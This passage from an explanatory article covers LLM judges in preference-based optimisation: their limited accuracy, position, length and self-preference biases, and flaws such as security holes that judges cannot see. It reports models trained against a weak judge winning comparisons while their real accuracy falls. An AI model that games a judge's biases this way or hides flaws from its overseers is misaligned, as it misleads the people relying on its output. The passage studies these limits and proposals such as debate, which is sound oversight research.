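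On 13 of 16 reasoning tasks, the method's instructions did better than three standard ways of prompting and another method that needs no correct answers. Its performance depended heavily on the judge. When two instructions led to different answers on a geometry task, the judge picked the correct one only 59% of the time. In a test with 20 candidate instructions, the search settled on instructions that ranked sixth to eighth in true accuracy. With a perfect judge, it found the best one by the fourth round. Replacing the judge with a stronger model, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, raised the 59% to 87% and led to better instructions.

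### When the judge is a language model

Lazzaro and colleagues propose using language models as judges in PBO as well. The main attraction is that this saves time and labour, and the judge need not be large. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) uses judges with fewer than 0.5 billion parameters, trained on a small set of human labels. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) cites an older result in which GPT-4 agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other.

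An agreement rate does not show whether the remaining disagreements are random. Suppose answer A is better than answer B by 0.2 noise units. A judge with only random error picks A 58% of the time, and the majority of 101 such verdicts is right about 95% of the time. Now suppose the judge also favours long answers, and B's length raises its rating by 0.5 units. The judge then picks A only 38% of the time, and the majority of 101 verdicts is wrong 99% of the time. More data increases the program's confidence in the wrong answer, and its error bars do not reflect the bias because they measure uncertainty about the judge's preferences.

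Some biases are easy to remove. For example, judges often favour the answer in a certain position, by as much as 10 to 15 percentage points according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026). The guide recommends asking the judge about each pair in both orders and recording a tie if the verdicts differ. This doubles the number of questions, so randomising the order is more practical when there are many pairs.

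Swapping the order of the answers does not correct a judge's preference for longer ones, though this preference can be small. In *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026), the longer answer won 53.7% of nearly 150,000 comparisons. However, those answers came from models that had not been trained to please the judge. A model that learns to write longer and longer answers could exploit the bias much further. *Judging the Judges* (2026) found that the bias differs between model families, so a correction that works for one judge may not work for another.

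Language models also tend to favour their own answers, as *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) notes in its review of earlier work. Using a judge from another family helps. Wu and colleagues had four other models re-score outputs that their original judge had scored, and their method kept its lead under all four. This makes simple favouritism unlikely, but re-scoring would not reveal a bias that all five models share. Models that can also judge answers about images have the same three biases, according to *MM-JudgeBias* (2026), so the owner of the photograph could not avoid these biases by having such a model judge the duels.

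Training against a weak judge can make a model less accurate while it appears to improve in the judge's comparisons. When Oh and colleagues used a small reward model as the judge, the trained models often won more than 90% of comparisons with their starting versions, but in some cases their accuracy on general tests fell by more than 10 points.

### Flaws the judge cannot see

Comparisons show what the judge prefers, so they do not directly reveal flaws the judge does not notice. Suppose the true quality of an answer is v + h, where v is the part the judge can see and h is the part it cannot. The chance that A beats B then depends only on v(A) − v(B). The results of the comparisons are equally probable whatever the values of h, so Bayes' rule leaves the program's probabilities for h unchanged unless other information links h to v. This holds for every pair, so no acquisition function can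 choose a comparison that reveals the flaw.

For example, a language model might write two computer programs with the same security hole, and the judge picks the tidier one. Thousands more comparisons would make the code tidier but leave the hole. If only one program has the hole, the judge still chooses by appearance, so training will favour the unsafe program when the safe one is longer or harder to read. The photograph has a similar problem if the owner's screen hides a colour cast that shows up in print. The owner would need a test print to see the cast, however many duels were run on that screen.

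This limit matters more as AI systems take on work that people find hard to check. Asghari and colleagues expect that comparing answers will become "too challenging for humans" as answers grow more complex. They suggest having an AI system explain why one answer is better, so that a person can check the explanation. Another proposal is for AI systems to debate the question in front of a human judge. Both methods could expose flaws that a person would miss alone, provided the person can tell a correct argument from a merely persuasive one.
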